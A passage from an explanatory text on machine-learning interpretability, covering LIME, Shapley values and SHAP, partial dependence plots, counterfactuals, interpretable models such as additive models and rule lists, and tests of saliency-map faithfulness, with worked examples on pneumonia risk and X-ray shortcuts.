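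LIME's default kernel width is large enough to make "local" a doubtful description. For d features, the width is √(0.75d), and a copy that differs from the original in k ranges has a weight of exp(−k / (1.5d)). Even a copy that differs in every range therefore has a weight of exp(−2/3), or 51% of the weight of a copy that differs in none.

The number of ranges also affects the explanation. When the model is itself a weighted sum, LIME's coefficient for a feature is the model's weight multiplied by the average gap between the middle of the input's range and the middles of the others. Suppose the data are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the input is just above 0. With four ranges, the middles are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the input falls in the range around 2.5. The gaps are 10, 5 and −5, which average 3.3. With five ranges, the middles are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and the input falls in the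 range around 0. The gaps now cancel, so the feature's coefficient is zero no matter how large its weight in the model is. In an experiment with ten features, Garreau and von Luxburg found that changing from four ranges to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

Repeated runs also give different answers because the copies are random. *OptiLIME* (2020) describes how a wider neighbourhood makes the coefficients more stable from run to run but makes the straight line fit the model less well.

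### Shapley values

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. To apply his method to a model, treat the features as players and the prediction as the payoff. Add the features one at a time, record how much each one changes the score, and average over every possible order. For the patient with a fever and a cough, starting from a patient with neither:

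| Order | Fever adds | Cough adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 10 − 0 = 10 | 60 − 10 = 50 |
| Cough, then fever | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 0 = 20 |
| Average | 25 | 35 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 60. For any number of features n, the formula is

Rᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order of the features.

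Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties. The shares add up to the whole payoff (efficiency, also called completeness). Two features that add the same amount to every set get equal shares (symmetry). A feature that never adds anything gets zero (dummy). If a payoff is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two (linearity).

The risk score shows why no other rule has all four properties. Split it into 10a, 20b and 30ab. The fever gets all 10 from the first part because the cough adds nothing there, and the cough gets all 20 from the second for the same reason. In 30ab the two symptoms are interchangeable, so each gets 15. Linearity then requires 10 + 15 = 25 for the fever and 20 + 15 = 35 for the cough. Sarpong and Commey outline the general proof, which similarly splits any value function into parts that are nonzero only when every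 member of some group is present. The four properties fix the shares in each part.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this result into machine learning under the name SHAP. They pointed out that LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and several other methods all explain a prediction as a weighted sum of features marked present or absent. Within that family, only Shapley values add up to the model's output, give nothing to missing features and are consistent. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution increases or stays the same regardless of the other features, its share does not fall.

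*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) showed that the Saabas method, an earlier way of explaining decision trees, lacks consistency. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) explains that this is because the method does not average over all orders of the features. For the patient, a single order would give the two symptoms either 10 and 50 or 40 and 20, depending on which came first.

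### The choice of baseline

Like Integrated Gradients, Shapley values depend on the baseline. Suppose the baseline is a patient with a cough but no fever (a = 0, b = 1). The baseline score is 20, which leaves 60 − 20 = 40 to divide. The fever adds all 40 whichever feature is added first, and the cough adds 0 because both patients have it.

| Baseline | Fever | Cough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom (score 0) | 25 | 35 | 60 |
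| Cough only (score 20) | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Both rows use the same model, patient and method, but the first explains why the patient scores higher than a healthy person, and the second explains why they score higher than someone who only has a cough. The cough is therefore the more important symptom in the first row and has no importance in the second.

The explanation for the X-ray film with no marker and a cloudiness of 0.9 depends on what the film is compared with. Compared with a black film, all of its 0.45 points come from the lungs. If it is instead compared with the average film at the first hospital, where half the films have a marker and the average cloudiness is, say, 0.4, the marker gets 4 × (0 − 0.5) = −2 and the lungs get 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.25. The missing marker is now the main reason for the low score, so a doctor could see the shortcut from this film alone.

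Integrated Gradients gives the same 25 and 35 for the patient when the baseline is neither symptom, but the two methods can disagree. For a²b at a = b = 1 with a baseline of zero, Shapley values are ½ each because the method only sets features to 0 or 1. Integrated Gradients also uses the slopes in between and gives ⅔ to a and ⅓ to b.

### The cost of every subset

An exact Shapley calculation needs the value of every subset of features, and n features have 2ⁿ subsets, which is about a million for 20 features and about a billion for 30. Software can instead average over a random sample of the orders in which features are added, but halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

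KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the shares at once with LIME's procedure. They proved that LIME's regression produces exact Shapley values if it has no complexity penalty and weights each subset by

π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of size |S|. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the formula to match the model at both, so the patient's shares must add up to 60. If the fever's share is R, the cough's is 60 − R. Fever alone and cough alone have equal weights, and their scores are 10 and 20. R must therefore minimise (10 − R)² + (20 − (60 − R))², which gives R = 25, as before.

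KernelSHAP's weights have little to do with how close a subset is to the full input. With ten features, a subset of one and a subset of nine both have a weight of 0.1, although the subset of one is much further from the full input. A subset of five has a weight of only 0.0014. KernelSHAP saves time by running the model on only a sample of the subsets, so its results are estimates.

TreeSHAP is exact, but it only works for models made of decision trees, which sort an input through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each path through a tree uses only a few features, so the algorithm can follow all the subsets down the tree together and track how they divide at each test. According to Sarpong and Commey, the amount of computation grows in proportion to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves (end points) and D the depth. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, this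 product is about 2.3 million. If the model had 50 features, listing every subset would mean going through more than a quadrillion of them.

### Correlated features

For tables of data, software usually replaces missing features with values from real records and averages the results, instead of using a single baseline. There are two ways to do this:

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

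E is the average, x_S is the input's values for the features in S, and X is a record from the data. The marginal version takes the values of the other features from any record, while the conditional version takes them only from records that match the input on the features in S. The two versions give the same result when the features are independent and usually differ when they are correlated.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one by assuming independent features. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warned that this assumption "may give very wrong explanations", even for a simple linear model, and modified KernelSHAP to handle dependent features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued instead that the marginal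 version is correct in its own right, because an explanation should show what happens to the output when someone sets an input to a given value.

Their example is a model that uses only x₁, applied to data in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. The table also includes a second model that gives the same output as the first for every record in the data. For the input (1, 1), both models output 1. Their average output is 0.5, so the remaining 0.5 is divided between the two features.

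| Model | Marginal: x₁, x₂ | Conditional: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 5.5, −5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Conditional Shapley values give x₂ credit in the first model, even though that model ignores x₂, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. Marginal Shapley values give x₂ zero. In the second model, however, the marginal values come from running the model on combinations that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The model outputs 11 for that combination, which makes the marginal values large even though no real record produces such an output.

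These large values are still useful if the model might be deployed where the two features no longer match. The models would then behave very differently, which could not be predicted from their conditional values because those are identical. The marginal version is also better for checking whether a model relies on a shortcut. If the hospital retrained its X-ray classifier to ignore the marker, the conditional version could still credit the marker, because films with a marker tend to show cloudy lungs.

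*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not in the model, so its marginal value was zero, but its conditional value was clearly not zero because it is correlated with the features the model used. They suggest that conditional values could help detect bias, for example when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out.

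They also tested both versions on loan applications. For each applicant, they set up to ten features to their average values, starting with the feature with the largest Shapley value. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal value is exactly the change in the score when a feature moves to its average. Still, the test shows that the marginal version suits an applicant who wants to change the bank's decision.

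In their other test, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They then trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did. A researcher looking for genes to study wants every promising candidate, including those the model skipped. Using a model designed to spread its weights across correlated genes also helped, even with marginal values.

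Conditional values are harder to calculate, because few records match the input on several features at once. One solution is to train a model to estimate v(S), which is the best prediction of the original model's output from the features in S alone. This normally takes a separate model for every subset. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, instead used TabPFN, which was pretrained on more than 100 million artificial datasets and can make predictions for a new table without further training. It was the most accurate method in most of their comparisons, and in the rest it was only slightly worse than the best and much faster. They only tested data with few enough features to go through every subset, so their study doesn't solve the problem of having 2ⁿ subsets.

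### What the axioms leave open

Companies and researchers often justify SHAP by the proof that Shapley values are unique. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) object in *Beyond Shapley Values* that the four properties only govern how to divide the subsets' values among the features. The properties don't help choose the value function, and no sharing rule can fix a bad choice. The marginal and conditional versions both satisfy Shapley's properties for their own value functions, yet they differ on whether an unused feature matters.

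Il Idrissi and colleagues consider efficiency the only property that an explanation needs, and they show that sharing rules other than Shapley values have it too. In one example, a model adds two independent features and ignores a third, which has a correlation of 0.9 with the first. Shapley values gave the ignored feature 20% of the variation in the model's output, while another rule, proportional marginal effects, gave it nothing and the other two 50% each. The sharing rule can therefore matter as well as the value function, although Il Idrissi and colleagues rank it second.

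In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) also question the axioms. They consider methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, give zero to features the model ignores, and give similar attributions to similar models. They prove that, for a smooth model, such a method's attributions equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that is small when the model is nearly linear. Methods that share these axioms will therefore tend to agree on nearly linear models, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is informative.

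Their alternative keeps linearity and drops the other axioms. They start with the simplest model, which outputs 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, decide what its attributions should be, and then build other models from many such boxes. One natural choice of boxes leads to a much older method, the partial dependence plot.

### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To draw one, set the feature to the same value in every record, leave everything else as it is, run the model on all the records and average the outputs. Then repeat this for other values:

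PDⱼ(t) = average over the records of f(record with feature j set to t)

At the first hospital, where cloudiness averages 0.4, the pneumonia classifier's average score is 0.2 without a marker and 4.2 with one. Changing cloudiness from 0 to 1 raises the average by only 0.5. These two plots show the shortcut without anyone having to pick the right film to explain.

An average can also hide effects that cancel out. In the model 30ab − 15a, where a is fever and b is cough, a fever adds 15 points for patients with a cough and subtracts 15 for the rest. If half the patients have a cough, the plot for fever is flat even though fever changes every patient's score. Plotting a separate line for each patient would reveal this. Correlated features are also a problem, as they are for marginal Shapley values, because setting one feature to a fixed value in every record can create combinations that never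 occur.

### Counterfactual explanations

A person who has been refused a loan may care less about how each feature contributed than about what would have changed the decision. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that produces a different output:

find x′ that minimises D(x, x′), subject to the model giving a different answer for x′

In the pneumonia example, the film without a marker scores 0.45, and the model answers "pneumonia" if the score is above 2. Completely white lungs would raise the score to just 0.5, so only adding a marker can change the answer. This reveals the shortcut, although the same film's attributions, measured from a black baseline, all went to the lungs.

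A counterfactual describes a change that would alter the decision rather than dividing up the score, and one decision may have several. Suppose a clinic admits patients who score at least 30 on the risk score. The patient with both symptoms scores 60, and removing either symptom would lower the score below 30. Both symptoms are therefore necessary for this patient's admission, although their Shapley values differ, at 25 and 35.

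The "smallest" change depends on how the distance D compares different features. Suppose a loan applicant is 4 points short, and each extra $1,000 of income adds half a point while each closed credit account adds 2. The applicant then needs either $8,000 more income or two fewer accounts. The model cannot determine which change is smaller, so whoever designs the explanation has to decide. They also have to exclude impossible changes, such as becoming younger. With images, a change too small to see can sometimes alter a network's answer, and a counterfactual of that kind contains nothing a person can recognise.

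## Which models can be read directly?

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values all probe a model from outside, which is unnecessary when the model is interpretable. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy people give up by using an interpretable model.

### Points, rules and trees

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a points-based score for predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. Four factors add one point each, including having two or more prior arrests and being 18 to 24 at release. Being 40 or older subtracts a point.

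| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A person released at 22 with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, so the risk is 73.1%. Anyone can redo this sum and see what would change it. A person could have written the score by hand, but a program called RiskSLIM chose both the facts and the points. It allows only whole numbers from −10 to 10 and minimises

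prediction error on the training data + λ × number of features with nonzero points

The number λ sets the penalty for complexity. If the error is the share of cases the model gets wrong, λ = 0.01 means that a new term must correct at least 1% of the training cases to be included.

Rule lists and decision trees can be read directly. A program called CORELS produced a rule list that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The explanation for any one person is the first rule that applies. In a decision tree, it is the path of yes-or-no answers that leads to the prediction. Older tree-building programs pick one question at a time without looking ahead, and Rudin warns that they might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

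### Adding up curves

In a weighted sum, every extra year of age has the same effect. That doesn't suit pneumonia, where the risk of dying is flat until about 50 and then climbs. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β is a baseline, and each f is a curve for one feature, which a reader can inspect as a graph. Software can also add terms for a few pairs of features, drawn as heatmaps. Explainable boosting machines, a popular version, build their curves from many small decision trees.

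In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a model of this kind to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Its score converts to a probability through 1 / (1 + e^−score), and its baseline of −2.197 corresponds to 10%. The example below is a patient aged 86 who has asthma and a fever above 41.5°C, and everything else about them is assumed to contribute zero. The age and fever contributions come from the model's graphs, with the fever's rounded to 1. The size of the asthma contribution is invented, but its sign matches the model's.

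| Term | Contribution | Running total | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.197 | −2.197 | 10% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.847 | 14% |
| Fever | +1.0 | −0.847 | 30% |
| Asthma | −0.3 | −1.147 | 24% |

Software shifts each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero, so each contribution compares the patient with the average patient. If the model has no pair terms, the contributions are exactly the marginal Shapley values of the score. Computing them doesn't require sampling subsets or choosing a neighbourhood.

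### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The minus sign for asthma had already caused a problem twenty years earlier. In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which is a weighted sum converted to a probability. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

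The project also tried a system that learned written rules. It was less accurate, but people could read it, and one of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule described the data correctly because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the intensive care that lowered their risk.

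More test data from the same hospitals would not have exposed this, because asthmatics there received the same care. The researchers reasoned that if the rule system had learned the pattern, the neural networks had too. They knew how to fix it, such as by retraining without asthmatics or removing the asthma feature, but they worried about patterns they couldn't see. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then recommend sending them home. The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients and chose logistic regression instead. It also had a negative weight for asthma, but anyone could see and change it.

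Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and the asthma graph again showed lower risk. Their model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly above random forests at 0.846 and logistic regression at 0.843, so the readable model performed no worse on these data. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it. For the patient above, deleting it raises the predicted risk from 24% to 30%, and changing it to +0.3 raises it to 37%. The graphs also showed lower risk for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause.

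A graph can show a suspicious pattern, but somebody with medical knowledge has to decide whether it is wrong and what should replace it. That decision also depends on how the model will be used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the unrepaired model is correct for insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under current care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

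### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. By a black box she means a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret. One of her reasons is that if a separate explanation matched a black box everywhere, it could replace the black box, so any such explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which people those are.

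Even an explanation that always agrees with the model could use different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so race could appear in the approximation even if COMPAS never used it.

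Explanations can also leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows that saliency maps for one photograph of a dog look almost the same for the classes "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them. Secrecy also makes it hard for people to combine a model's output with what they know. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and a judge who doesn't know that can't correct for it. Complicated models are also more prone to data entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, and if staff mistype 1% of them, independently of one another, 73% of forms contain at least one mistake. The three rules from CORELS use only age, sex and prior offences, and Rudin reports that they match COMPAS's error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

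She proposes that governments consider banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require companies to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are.

Some of these objections are narrower than they seem. The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to methods that build a substitute model, as LIME does. Occlusion and counterfactual explanations report outputs the black box actually gave, so they can be incomplete without being false. A partial dependence plot of the 1990s neural network would probably have revealed the asthma pattern if somebody had thought to plot asthma. COMPAS is also a poor example of complexity, since Rudin says its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The argument about incompleteness is still strong, because a reader of a short formula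 sees every term, including those nobody thought to ask about. Whether a short formula is the better choice depends on how much less accurate it is.

### The Rashomon set

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily costs accuracy, at least when the data are tables with meaningful columns. Her technical argument concerns the Rashomon set, which contains every model that performs almost as well as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a Japanese film in which characters give conflicting accounts of the same murder. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines the set as

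R = { f in F such that L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

F is the set of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the best model, and ε is the largest gap in error from f* that still counts as "almost as well".

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, illustrate this with credit records from the scoring company FICO. They trained seven kinds of model to predict who would fail to repay. An additive model was the most accurate on test data, at 73.8%. If ε is 2 percentage points, the set includes every model with an accuracy of at least 71.8%. Logistic regression (73.1%), boosted trees (72.3%), an eight-layer neural network (72.2%) and two others qualify, and only the random forest (69.7%) does not. A decision tree with seven end points reached about 72%. The models' results varied by around two points between test samples, so their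 exact order means little. FICO had supplied the data for a competition to explain black boxes, and the organisers had not expected an interpretable model to do as well as a black box.

If every complicated model has a simple one that gives nearly the same predictions, then many widely differing complicated models in the Rashomon set must have many simple counterparts. Noise makes the set large. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on luck, which hides small differences between models, so many of them get similar scores.

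Rudin and colleagues apply this argument to tables of data with noisy outcomes, such as loan and parole records. The argument is weaker where chance plays little part in the outcome, as with the species of a bird in a clear photograph, or where no simple model performs nearly as well as a complicated one. A drawback of a large set is that its models can rely on quite different features.

### How large is the accuracy gap on tables?

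The evidence up to 2025 mostly supports Rudin. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that black boxes outperform additive models, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as strong evidence against a trade-off.

*XNNTab* (2025) reports more mixed results from comparing models on seven datasets by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On five datasets, the better of logistic regression and a decision tree came within 0.05 of XGBoost, a leading program for boosted trees. On the other two, it trailed by 0.10 and 0.19. The paper's own interpretable neural network cut those gaps to 0.06 and 0.004, so a weak result for the simplest models doesn't prove that a task needs a black box.

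The choice of interpretable model therefore matters. Billa and colleagues tested nine interpretable methods on 137 tables where the answer is a number, and seven on 79 tables where it is one of two classes. Explainable boosting machines ranked first on the numerical tasks, ahead of methods that search for a short equation, while plain linear models were near the bottom. Explainable boosting machines also had a slight lead on classification, but most of the other methods had no stable order. Some of the most readable models took far longer to train. A program that searches for the best small tree took about a hundred times as long as an ordinary tree program, and produced smaller trees with similar accuracy. The study included no black boxes, so it doesn't measure the gap between them and interpretable models.

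Black boxes have since improved. TabPFN, which Olsen and Christensen used to estimate Shapley values, is one of a group of large networks called tabular foundation models. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) publicly ranks models on 51 tables by Elo rating, as in chess. A 400-point lead means winning ten comparisons for every one lost. In the ranking that *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports, a foundation model called EXAONE-Tabular has 1,747 points, and CatBoost, a boosted-tree program with carefully tuned settings, has 1,382. With that lead, EXAONE-Tabular would win about 89% of comparisons. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,676 points for its own foundation model, which ranked only 11th of 99 methods.

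Matching boosted trees, as additive models did in the earlier comparisons, therefore no longer means matching the best black box. But Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins, not by how much. A bank might give up a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy for a model its staff can check, but not five points. Under Rudin's weaker proposal, the bank would know how much accuracy it was giving up.

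### Simple in form, too large to follow

Some models have a readable form but are too large to read in full. Caruana and colleagues also trained an additive model on 195,901 hospital patients to predict who would return within 30 days. It matched boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.783 against 0.784, but it had more than 4,000 terms. Nobody could study that many graphs, so they showed the six largest contributions for each of three patients. One patient had a 93% predicted risk, mainly because of 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. That is a good local explanation, but finding a fault like the asthma term would mean looking through thousands of curves. Sorting them by size would help only if the dangerous one happened to be large.

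Even a single graph can be too complicated to read. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the pair terms of explainable boosting machines have such irregular contours that practitioners can't interpret them or compare them with what they know. Koike's alternative forces every pair term into a simple hill shape. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pair terms and nearly as accurate as those with them. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that different settings can also produce additive models with about the same accuracy but noticeably different curves. A jagged curve may therefore reflect the settings more than the data.

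### Images and text

Additive models suit tables because a column such as age means something by itself, unlike a single pixel. A word means more than a pixel, but a model that adds up a score for each word must give "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same total. Interpretable models for images and language therefore need units larger than single pixels or words, which a network has to learn.

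Prototype networks compare patches of a new photograph with stored parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and multiply each similarity by a weight. If the head matches at 0.9 with a weight of 2, the network adds 1.8 to the score for that species. Rudin reports that these networks are roughly as accurate as the black boxes they came from, and stresses that the explanation is the calculation the network actually performs.

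The arithmetic is faithful, but the similarities come from a neural network. The network can represent two patches with similar numbers even when they look unrelated to a person, so the explanation "this looks like that" may not make sense to the reader. It may also be unclear which part of the picture the network compared. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) raise this doubt about ProtoPFormer, a prototype network built on a vision transformer, because attention mixes information from different patches.

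In a concept bottleneck model, one network estimates concepts that people have named, such as "cloudy lungs", and a simple formula turns the estimates into an answer. A doctor can correct a wrong concept and see how the answer changes. But the estimates can carry information beyond the named concepts. Suppose the X-ray hospital trains such a model, which answers "pneumonia" whenever its estimate for cloudy lungs is above 0.3. Cloudy films get 0.9, clear films without a marker get 0.1, and clear films with a marker get 0.4. A doctor would read both 0.1 and 0.4 as "probably not cloudy", and a check that rounds the estimates to yes or no would find no mistakes. Yet the marker determines the answer for every clear film. Training can produce this leak when it rewards correct final answers as well as correct concepts. Rounding each estimate to 0 or 1 before the final formula closes this leak, but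 it also discards real uncertainty about the lungs.

Jeanneret and colleagues measured how much accuracy a stricter design loses. Their Hindered Transformer is a vision transformer that mostly keeps image patches from exchanging information, so the final score is a sum of contributions from small regions. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the larger version classified 75.0% of images correctly, while an ordinary transformer of the same class reached 83.6%, so the Hindered Transformer made about 50% more errors. ProtoPFormer reached 84.9% on photographs of birds, compared with about 83% for ordinary transformers of its size, but it doesn't keep its patches separate.

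Another of their experiments suggests that accuracy depends partly on combining information across patches. When they let neighbouring patches mix through a learned filter, accuracy in a small version rose from 65.6% to 75.9%, but the contributions of individual regions became harder to separate. Rudin's claim that some kinds of interpretability needn't reduce accuracy in vision has support for narrow tasks such as naming bird species. For general photographs, the strictest design is substantially less accurate, and its map shows where the evidence is but not what the network recognised there.

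### Do attention weights count as an explanation?

Transformers, which include nearly all current language models, use attention weights to mix words or image patches. A weight of 0.9 on a word doesn't necessarily mean that the word mattered most, though the weights are easy to read that way because they are positive and add up to 1.

*Attention is not Explanation* (2019), by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, challenged that reading. They found that attention weights in text classifiers often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could give almost the same prediction. For example, if two words both supply the value 2, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2, and swapping the weights also gives 2. A word with a large weight can also contribute nothing. If the first word has a weight of 0.9 but supplies 0, and the second has a weight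 of 0.1 and supplies 5, the output is 0.5, all of it from the second word.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that whether attention weights explain a model's output depends on what people want from an explanation, and that weights constructed for a single input are not ones the trained model would produce. They also tested how useful the weights were to a simpler model that had to rely on them. The constructed weights did badly, which suggests that the original weights had captured something real about the text.

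Both sides can be right because they ask for different things. An attention weight correctly records how one step mixed its inputs. To get an attribution, you also have to multiply the weight by the value it carries and follow the result through the later layers. In the Hindered Transformer, that calculation is exact for the final score. Jeanneret and colleagues compared the resulting contributions with a map made from attention weights alone by starting with a blank image and restoring the regions each map ranked highest. On ImageNet, the network's confidence recovered faster with the contributions. In an ordinary transformer, later layers transform and mix the values again, so you can't read the contributions directly from the weights.

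## How can an explanation be tested against the model?

Researchers have no known correct explanation of a large network to compare with a saliency map, which is meant to show the pixels the network relied on, so they have looked for indirect tests. The most obvious test is whether the map looks right, but this measures plausibility instead of faithfulness.

One such test is the pointing game, which counts a map as a hit if its brightest point falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) object to this in *RISE* with the example of a car on a road. If the network recognises cars partly by the road, an accurate map highlights the road, and the pointing game may count it as a miss. For the X-ray classifier, the game would reward a map that highlights the lungs instead of the marker.

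### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that need no human judgement. The deletion test removes pixels from the image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the network's probability for the class after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so the probability should rise quickly. Each test's score is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed or added, so a good map scores low on deletion and high on insertion.

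Take the film with a marker and a cloudiness of 0.2, and cut it into four equal squares. One contains the marker, two contain a lung each, and one is empty. The probability of pneumonia is 1 / (1 + e^(2 − s)), where s is the pneumonia score and 2 is the fixed score for "no pneumonia". Black squares remove whatever they cover. One map ranks the marker highest, and another ranks the lungs highest and the marker lowest:

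| Share of film removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker first | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Lungs first | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.79 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives the area under the curve, which for the top row is 0.25 × (0.89/2 + 0.13 + 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.12/2) = 0.22. The map that starts with the marker gets the better score, as it should. In the insertion test on a black film, the areas are 0.79 for the marker map and 0.22 for the lung map, so the two tests agree.

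If the software covers the squares with white instead, covering the marker doesn't change the score, because a white corner counts as a marker. Whitening the lungs raises the score. The areas become 0.91 for the accurate map and 0.92 for the wrong one, so the test barely distinguishes them.

Petsiuk and colleagues knew that replacing pixels could introduce misleading evidence. For example, if pixels appear in an oval region on a plain canvas, a network may call the picture a balloon. They therefore started the insertion test from a blurred copy, which has no sharp outlines. Blurring works badly for deletion because a good network can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings, so they used a constant colour for that test.

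How spread out a map is also affects its score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion gives better scores to sharp maps and insertion to spread-out ones, since insertion then adds back useful secondary parts of the picture early. The paper recommends deletion because its first altered images are still close to the original, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from it.

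Another test of this kind removes various sets of features and checks whether the sets with the largest total attribution also cause the largest change in output. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists ten such tests and says that they often give conflicting results. To address this, it trains a separate network to produce explanations that score well on all ten. The network's high scores are weaker evidence of faithfulness than the same scores would be for other methods, because it was trained to produce explanations with the properties the tests measure.

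### Retraining on the damaged images

If the probability falls when half of a photograph's pixels are greyed out, the cause may be the loss of important pixels or just that the network saw nothing like the altered picture in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the second effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using ResNet-50, a standard image network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks they trained on similarly damaged photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there.

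Their test, remove and retrain, builds on this result. Hooker and colleagues rank the pixels in every training and test image with the method under test, then replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. They train a new network from scratch on the damaged images and measure its accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the more information the removed pixels carried. They also try two rankings that ignore the network, one random and one from a Sobel filter (a simple formula for finding edges), and any method worth using should beat both.

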